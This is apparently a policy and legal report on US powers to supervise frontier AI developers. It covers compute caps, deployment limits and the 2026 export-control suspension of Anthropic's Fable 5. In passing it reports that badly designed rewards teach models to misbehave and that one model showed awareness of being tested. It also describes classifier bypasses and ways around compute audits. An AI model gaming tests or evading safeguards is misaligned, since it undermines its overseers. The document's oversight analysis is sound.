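| Safety staff and an independent monitor | Arguable | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Clear | Absent |
| Limits on internal access and tools | Arguable | Arguable | Clear in an emergency | Arguable | Clear | Arguable |
| Cap on training compute | Arguable | Absent | Arguable | Absent | Clear | Absent |
| Release ban | Arguable | Arguable | Clear in an emergency | Clear | Clear | Arguable |
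| Halt to one training run | Arguable | Absent | Clear in an emergency | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Limits on outside users or uses | Arguable | Clear | Clear in an emergency | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Replaced management | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Withdrawal of a model in service | Arguable | Clear | Clear in an emergency | Arguable | Clear in an emergency | Clear in an emergency |
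| Custody of weights | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The marks for current US law are generous, particularly for compute caps and halted training. Both would need an aggressive reading of a statute Congress wrote for another purpose. The "clear" marks in the first row cover outside verifiers or government evaluators, but not necessarily the power to set the number of safety staff. MONITOR has several "arguable" marks because a regulator that can refuse a licence can often attach conditions to one, such as limits on who may use the model.

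None of the four bills would let officials replace a developer's management or take custody of its weights. A separate Senate bill, reproduced by congress.wiki, only calls for proposals on oversight of superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". SAFE AI covers the lower rungs of the ladder best, and FRONTIER covers the emergency orders best. A drafter could combine them, but officials would have little except emergency powers at first because of SAFE AI's 18-month delay.

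Any of these powers also needs an agency able to use it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill establishes the official responsible for its rules in a single line of the definitions. The example of the thrift regulator, with its five lawyers, shows why the office's setup matters.

### Free speech

A developer's first constitutional challenge would probably rest on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens, and a release ban could look like one. LawAI notes that courts in the 1990s held that source code can be protected expression and struck down export rules against publishing encryption software.

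The case for restricting weights is stronger than the case for restricting source code. LawAI argues that source code can communicate ideas to a programmer, whereas weights only tell a computer what to do and nobody can read them. A developer might reply that people publish weights so that others can study them. Courts haven't settled the question, which matters most for downloadable models. It mostly doesn't arise under existing export rules, because they exempt software that anyone can obtain freely, but an order against publishing weights would raise it.

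Orders about a model's outputs raise a different problem, because those outputs may be protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Other courts may disagree, and users could claim a right to receive information even if the model has no right to speak.

Much would depend on why the government acted. Courts are more lenient when a rule targets conduct and restricts speech only incidentally. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the US, because Congress was concerned about a foreign government's access to data, not what users said. An order against Developer A would be safest if it cited an act such as breaking into a network, and highly vulnerable to challenge if it cited the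 model's political answers. Compute caps and training halts are easier to defend than most orders because they restrict the use of chips, not what the model may discuss.

### Hearings and court review

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means giving notice and holding a hearing first. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies, and two leading cases come from banking. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court let federal officials take over a savings and loan association before any hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it upheld the suspension of an indicted bank president without a prior hearing, partly because the law guaranteed a prompt one afterwards.

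These cases help a supervisor who needs to halt a run before holding a hearing. They help less with slower measures, where officials have time to hear the developer first. The 1947 decision also relied on banking's long history of close supervision, which frontier AI lacks. A licensing law like the one Wills proposes would narrow that difference.

FRONTIER's July version has a workable procedure. A developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed. A final order lasts 90 days and will often expire before an appeal is over, so the developer's protection depends more on the quality of the hearing than on the right of appeal.

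Courts have become less willing to let agencies stretch old statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Two years earlier, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. An order halting frontier training might well be such a decision. An "arguable" power may be enough if a developer chooses to cooperate, but it is a poor basis for an order that the developer will challenge in court.

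The law also limits how agencies can impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could not use its own in-house judges to fine someone for fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Attorney General would sue to collect fines for breaching the verification rules. Roll Call reports that the Kill Switch bill would let Homeland Security charge companies the daily fines itself. That would invite a similar challenge.

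### How much discretion to allow

The argument for wide discretion is that Congress will guess wrong about what to regulate. The July version of FRONTIER lets officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As algorithms improve, a model below the threshold could pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would have no power under the bill to restrict it. A statute can also allow too few remedies, for example by permitting only shutdowns.

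Discretion also lets officials punish a developer they dislike or spare one they favour, and a developer punished this way may not be able to prove it. The risk is greater with AI than with banking because the government buys from AI developers and uses their most sensitive products. An official could present a contract dispute as a safety concern. Discretion does not guarantee that officials will act, either, as the thrift crisis showed.

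On the lower rungs, where mistakes do little harm, a supervisor can choose freely. The case for strict limits is strongest where an order would cut off a model's users or take its weights. For those orders, the statute should name the measure and copy FRONTIER's written findings and expiry dates. The rules on which models are covered need some flexibility in both directions, and officials should be able to add a smaller model if they publish evidence of what it can do.

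FRONTIER's July version would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would stop an administration that could not meet the bill's standard of proof from using export controls instead. It would also leave officials without a fallback if a court blocked the Secretary's order while the danger was real. Congress could reduce that risk and keep most of the limit's protection by letting officials use other powers for a few days while a court hears an urgent appeal.

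## Capping the growth of training compute

A cap on training compute limits how much computing a developer may use to make new models but leaves its existing models in service. It is one of the measures on the first rung of the draft ladder. US officials have already capped the growth of a large bank and the output of an aircraft manufacturer, and both caps are useful precedents for drafting one for AI.

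### Wells Fargo and Boeing

Under the U.S. Code, an undercapitalised bank ordinarily may not let its average total assets in a quarter exceed the previous quarter's average unless the growth fits an accepted capital plan and its equity is rising fast enough relative to its assets to restore its capital within a reasonable time. The average covers every business day, so a bank can't comply by selling assets just before the quarter ends. If the bank's condition worsens, its regulator can tighten the limit or order it to reduce its assets.

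The Federal Reserve used a different power to cap Wells Fargo's growth, and did so because of consumer abuses rather than low capital. The bank had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) attributes the problems to a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve capped the company's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make consumer loans, and it agreed to replace four directors.

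The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018), to which Wells Fargo consented, barred the bank from letting its average assets over the current and previous quarters exceed the 2017 figure without written approval. Both figures came from a form the bank already filed. To get the cap lifted, the bank had to write plans within 60 days for better board oversight and risk management, have them accepted, carry them out and pass a review by outside experts. The Federal Reserve could add restrictions if progress was too slow.

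Wells Fargo executives expected to satisfy the regulator in about a year, but the asset cap lasted more than seven. Levitt reports in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that the bank and the regulator needed months just to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant. The bank also kept finding new faults, including a pile of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that the assets of other large US banks grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent during the cap. Levitt puts the bank's missed profits at roughly $36 billion.

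The cap also limited emergency lending during the pandemic. Wells Fargo calculated that it had room under the cap for only $10 billion of government-backed small-business loans. The Federal Reserve (2020) exempted those loans from the cap in April 2020, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million of them by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out.

The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the order the following March, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026). The bank fixed its management, and the growing cost of the cap gave it a strong reason to. But the order also required those fixes directly, so we can't tell from this case how much the cap contributed.

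After a panel missing four key bolts blew off a new 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025) calls the cap unprecedented. On 17 October 2025, the FAA raised it to 42 after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). Boeing's chief executive had predicted an eventual rise to about 47, according to Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*.

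For much of 2024, however, the cap made no difference. Investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks kept output well below 38 a month, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025). A compute cap could easily make no difference either if the supervisor counted the wrong thing.

### What to count

An order to Developer A might read:

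> Developer A shall not use more than 2 × 10^26 operations of training compute in any 90 consecutive days without the supervisor's prior written approval.

The cap is Developer A's total training compute for last quarter. The approval clause, borrowed from the Wells Fargo order, would let the supervisor make an exception if, for example, Developer A had to retrain its flagship model to fix a security flaw.

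The supervisor could instead cap only the largest training run, which is simple but would restrict very little. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, according to a Chinese news article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

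Capping total compute across all training runs would stop Developer A from splitting its work into several smaller runs. But it would leave out the experiments in which researchers find better algorithms and data. The widest option covers these experiments too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts all computing that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments, producing and filtering data, training, and the developer's own use of AI for any of these. In the paper's example of an unrestricted company, such work takes about two-thirds of all computing.

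The widest option suits a developer whose capabilities are growing faster than its safeguards, but it creates borderline cases. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition. They propose that developers describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the developers classed as unrelated to capabilities. The order could also set aside a fixed allowance for the safety work in Developer A's remediation plan, so the two sides needn't argue about every project. For the rest of this example, suppose Developer A's total under the widest option is still 2 × 10^26.

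The order must count the computing used in reinforcement learning. This stage follows pretraining, which is a model's first training on huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts and updating the model both use computing, and both should count. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of pretraining would suit AI less well as companies turned to other methods.

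A cap that covers only pretraining could make models less safe. Kaplan argues that developers would respond by applying more reinforcement learning to smaller models, and that a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. According to 机器之心, Anthropic scored four recent models for misbehaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored worst, at 3.19, and the most capable, Fable 5.2, scored best, at 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

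The compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data should also count. Customer conversations are harder to classify because the compute behind them served a customer first. The order should count that compute only when Developer A trains on the conversations. Ordinary business would use up the allowance if all of it counted, but some must count because Developer A could otherwise give its service away to collect training data. Failed runs should also count, or the developer would have a reason to label its large experiments as failures.

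The averaging period matters more for computing than for bank assets, because a company can start or stop using chips within a day. Under a two-quarter average like Wells Fargo's, Developer A could use 4 × 10^26 operations in one quarter and none in the next, putting twice the intended quarterly limit into one model. With calendar-quarter limits, the developer could also use one quarter's allowance at the end of March and the next quarter's at the start of April. A running 90-day total, updated daily, prevents both problems.

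The supervisor also has to choose a baseline. Comparing each quarter with the previous one, as the ordinary bank rule does, would permanently cut the allowance of a developer that was between large runs. A baseline from one unusually busy quarter might not restrict the developer at all. The average of the four quarters before the order is safer, and a developer that expects a cap would gain less from a burst of training beforehand. In this example, Developer A's average is also 2 × 10^26.

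### How to check the total

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job it runs, with the type of chip, the hours, the person responsible and the data. Because chips differ in speed, the company would convert the hours into a common unit. It would then separate capability work from the rest and estimate how many chips sat idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. If the cap is written in operations, the auditor also needs an agreed way to convert chip-hours into operations, since chips rarely run at full speed.

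The supervisor can compare these logs with other companies' records. Cloud companies charge by the chip and the hour, so their bills show how much computing Developer A rented. For chips it owns, inspectors can check delivery records and count the machines. The hours in the logs, plus idle hours, should equal the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. If the total is lower, some work is missing from the logs.

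Electricity use gives a rougher check. Suppose each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. To use its whole allowance in 90 days, Developer A would need about 64,000 of these chips, which would draw about 90 megawatts. If its training sites drew 200 megawatts, the supervisor should ask why. But the supervisor can't tell from power readings whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so the readings give only an upper limit on how much training took place.

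Dean and Larsen concede that logs and an ordinary audit would not be enough against a developer determined to cheat. The developer could use unlogged computing, such as chips rented abroad or through another company, or it could label capability research as something else. Some customers' contracts also forbid the developer to keep transcripts, which leaves auditors less to examine. Dean and Larsen think that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even against serious attempts to cheat.

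Some of the necessary records already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. A supervisor would still need the power to demand such access from companies that do not offer it.

### What better algorithms do to a cap

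A more basic problem is that the same computing buys more capability every month. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after t years a fixed budget does the work of 6^t times as much computing at the start:

effective compute = training compute × 6^t

At sixfold growth a year, training efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.45 (6^0.5) in six months. If the supervisor freezes Developer A at 2 × 10^26 operations a quarter, that budget will then be equivalent to about 4.9 × 10^26 operations at the original efficiency. To keep effective compute level, the supervisor would have to cut the cap by 36 percent every three months, to about 0.8 × 10^26 operations a quarter after six months.

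The sixfold estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues also looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. This method, which they consider quite unreliable, gave yearly gains ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Work done by 2 × 10^26 operations after six months | Cap that would hold effective compute level |
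|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 6-fold | 4.9 × 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| 10-fold | 6.3 × 10^26 | 0.6 × 10^26 |
| 400-fold | 40 × 10^26 | 0.1 × 10^26 |

The errors in auditing computing use are small compared with this range. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they improve by 6 percent in about 12 days.

A single industry-wide rate may also be wrong for a particular developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If the cap pushed Developer A towards smaller runs, its algorithms might improve more slowly than the industry's, and a supervisor who applied the sixfold figure would restrict its compute too much.

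A simple freeze would still slow Developer A down. If the company would otherwise have doubled its computing over the next year, the freeze would reduce the growth in its effective compute from twelvefold to sixfold, or less if the cap also covered the experiments that produce better algorithms.

Whether it would be much less depends on how far computing limits research. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the size of a single run has become a poor guide to capability. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar case using a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

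software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Researchers need computing to test their ideas. In this model, software progresses ten times as fast if labour and computing both grow tenfold, but only about 3.5 times as fast if labour grows tenfold while a cap holds computing constant. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulations that restrict research computing.

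The reply is that 3.5 times is still a large increase, and AI agents can add labour quickly. The figure also depends on assumed exponents. But AI agents run on chips too, so if the cap counts the compute they use, Developer A can add agents only by taking chips from experiments or making the agents more efficient. This is the best argument for the wide definition, because a cap on training runs alone would let the company add as many agents as it could afford.

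### Limiting capability growth directly

The SAFE AI Act draft would let a supervisor limit how fast capabilities grow instead of limiting compute. Developer A might have to keep its best model from improving by more than a set amount each quarter, whether the gains came from more chips or better algorithms. The supervisor would not have to estimate algorithmic progress, but it would need a reliable measure of capability.

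Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* common limits on loss and other measures, which developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. Developers calculate loss after pretraining by testing how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and it falls as the predictions improve. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a much better measure than compute alone because it also captures gains in efficiency.

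Loss is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per piece. This matters less when an order applies to one developer, because the supervisor can compare that developer's new models with its earlier ones.

The more serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models with almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also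 make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss.

A combined index is harder to manipulate, because a developer would have to weaken its products or lie about them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. But the cause of the increase is disputed, and so is the pace a supervisor should treat as normal. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's increase may have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, not from AI speeding up its research. A limit based on Anthropic's earlier pace would allow progress about half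 as fast as one based on its present pace.

Such rates are hard to establish, as Anthropic's own safety policy shows. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one threshold in the policy applies when capabilities grow twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR spent months studying the company's progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A supervisor could demand to see everything but would still have to defend one interpretation in court.

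A capability limit also takes effect late, because a developer can measure a model's final score only after training it. The order would have to bar Developer A from using a model that exceeded the limit, even internally, and the tests would have to cover unreleased models too. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model.

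The most practical order would cap computing and use capability tests to adjust the cap. Each quarter, evaluators would test Developer A's best model, released or not. If it had improved by more than the order allowed, the next quarter's cap would fall by a fixed percentage. The supervisor would not have to guess how fast algorithms were improving, and a testing error would affect the developer's computing cap rather than its permission to use a finished model. The order should specify the tests and the percentage in advance, so that Developer A can plan its training and a court can check the calculation.

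## Narrowing who can use a model and for what

If criminals have found a way around the safeguards on Developer A's flagship model, the supervisor has to limit what the model will do or who may use it, because a cap on training compute doesn't affect a model that people already use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of the options, sorted into limits on users, on how often people use the model, on its features and on its uses, with shutdown as the last resort.

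O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to combine measures to suit the threat. A supervisor also has to consider how each measure affects users who have done nothing wrong. The measures range from blocking a class of requests, which affects those users least, to withdrawing the model, which affects them most.

### From blocked requests to withdrawal

To block a class of requests, a developer needs classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and stop the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on one of the company's most capable models. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the blocking threshold still gets nothing dangerous.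 This extra blocking annoys people doing ordinary programming. If Developer A's 30 million users each sent ten requests a day, a classifier that wrongly stopped one in a thousand would block 300,000 harmless requests a day.

An inspector can check a block by opening ordinary accounts, without telling the developer, and sending both banned and harmless requests. If the classifier stops all 300 banned requests in a test, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of similar requests. But attackers will try other kinds of requests, so the inspector also needs skilled testers who look for new ways to get past the classifier. The inspector needs the harmless requests because a developer could pass the first test by blocking nearly everything.

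Usage limits cap how many requests a user can send in an hour, or how many people or applications can use the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit and finds that users can now run agents without interruption, including for a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. Such limits work against harms that depend on volume, but do little where a single answer is dangerous. An attacker can also get around them by opening more accounts: with a limit of 100 requests an hour, someone with 500 accounts can still send 50,000. The developer therefore needs to count each account's requests and link accounts that belong to the same person. An inspector can check the limit by running a test account past it and comparing the request logs with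 the bills.

A supervisor might instead remove the model's tools, such as web browsing or running code, or reduce its autonomy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest stopping a model from setting itself new sub-goals, or letting it answer questions but not carry out tasks. The developer needs a separate switch for each tool, and an inspector can try to use a banned tool from a test account and search the logs for uses after the ban. Removing tools works well when they run on the developer's machines but badly when customers connect them themselves, because a customer can write software that turns the model's plain text into actions. O'Brien and colleagues proposed these limits in 2023, when agents were much weaker, so a supervisor should test them with a developer before relying on them in an emergency.

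Restricting a model to vetted users is a bigger step, because everyone else loses access to it. Anthropic did this from the start with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. Only a small number of partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another developer released new models first to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the government's request.

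To vet its customers, a developer must know who they are. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is hardest for people who reach the model through another company's application. The developer needs contracts that oblige those companies to share what they know about their users. An inspector can trace a sample of approved customers to real organisations, then compare the approved list with the accounts that accessed the model.

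The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, already asks for similar records when companies sell certain AI chips to China. Sellers must describe how the buyer screens its customers and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Even a good list of approved customers can fail if attackers break into an approved account. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company shuts out its approved customers for that reason.

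Withdrawal is the simplest measure to carry out, but the developer has to close every route to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for alternative model names, automatic routing and cloud resellers that might still lead to a suspended model, and to record when access ended and which model replaced it. An inspector could check the same routes by requesting the model under every name from the developer and each reseller. The developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if nobody knows whether they share the fault, and it should have a substitute ready for customers who can't go without.

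### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

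The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed in service.

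The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, explains why the company could not simply filter its users. People sign up with an email address and don't have to state their nationality. Software that disguises a user's location is cheap and common. An American could also lawfully ask the model a question and then forward the answer to a foreigner.

The government did not publish its reasons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest account of its case, which comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed that it could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or take the model down, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Commerce Department greenlights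 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration also told reporters the company had failed to respond seriously.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June, Anthropic added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

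If those tests are right, taking Fable 5 away from attackers achieved little, because they could have used something else. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had filed for a stock market listing only weeks before. The company reports that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Neither of Anthropic's statements addresses Sacks's claim that the company refused an earlier request to fix the fault. The claim matters even if the fault was minor, because a supervisor can reasonably take stronger action against a developer that won't investigate a credible warning, as long as the supervisor gave the warning clearly and can prove it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concerns, and whether Anthropic had seen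 the evidence and had a chance to respond.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic added a new classifier and promised closer cooperation.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce usually controls exports by publishing rules and lists. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one as broadly as it did with Anthropic.

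Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia or one of several other listed countries. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines that use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other listed military items in support of a military intelligence agency. The provision could justify keeping a model from Russian military intelligence, but it is hard to see how it justifies keeping one from a programmer in Canada.

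Under the same regulation, officials must review licence applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic's right to apply was less useful than it appeared from the letter.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce can impose interim controls by informing a company directly, as it did here. But the power covers only technologies that agencies have already identified through a joint process with a public comment period, according to the text published by FindLaw. Commerce could hardly have completed that process for two models released three days earlier, though it might argue that it had already identified a wider category that included them.

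Section 4817 also forbids Commerce to use this power on technology described in § 1702(b), which contains the exemption for "informational materials" in emergency sanctions law. A customer facing controls under section 4817 might therefore have a better argument for the exemption than Harvard Law Review's blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests. The essay treats the exemption as a limit the export regulations lack.

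Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting or transferring something. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. The regulations treat such a release, which lawyers call a deemed export, as an export to that person's home country. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on the technology or source code in speech or writing.

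Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have been trying to control. The weights fit the rules best, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic let a foreign engineer handle them, that was probably a release. But the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them wouldn't affect customers. It would mainly exclude foreign staff, including some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

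Commerce might also control particular answers as technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool could qualify. The user receives the answer, so there is no doubt that it was released. This theory would support an order to block those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, which was disputed. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than any kind of answer.

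The remaining argument, that using the model is itself an export, is weak. A customer sends a question and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Harvard essay adds that BIS declined in a 2016 rule to treat merely potential access to technology as a release.

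Congress seems to have thought existing law did not give BIS power over remote access. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to grant that power, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Commerce could reply that legislators often pass a bill to settle doubt about what the law already covers. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), an announcement from Senator McCormick's office, slightly supports that reply because it describes the existing statute as not explicitly addressing remote access, which is a weaker claim than calling remote access exempt.

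The Harvard essay expects Commerce to argue that giving a foreign user access to a model amounts to a release, because the user can extract the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

The essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be odd to treat distillation, which is also slow and imperfect, more strictly. The comparison is persuasive when the user is a foreigner inside the United States, but the object-code exclusion does not apply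 to items sent abroad. For users abroad, Commerce would still have to explain what item it thought Anthropic had sent them.

Although Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" and the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain", both accept that export law probably covers access to the weights and doubt that it covers ordinary use. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which provisions Commerce had used. The published letter weakened the government's position, because Lutnick had relied on a rule about certain countries' military intelligence to restrict foreigners from every country. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes the best general argument for the government, that export law has always covered intangible technology with both civilian and military uses. That is a good reason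 to control the weights, but it does not show that answering a user's question is an export.

Commerce would probably have had trouble defending the worldwide ban in court. It might have been able to defend a narrower order, such as one covering the weights or the military intelligence agencies named in its regulation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also have used 0Y521, a holding category on its control list, to publish technical thresholds that applied to every developer. That would have taken longer, but other companies would have known which rules applied to them.

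Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had lost access to Fable 5 partly because it employs developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion argued that no existing export classification covered cloud-hosted models and asked the judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the government's theory, so Commerce could try it again.

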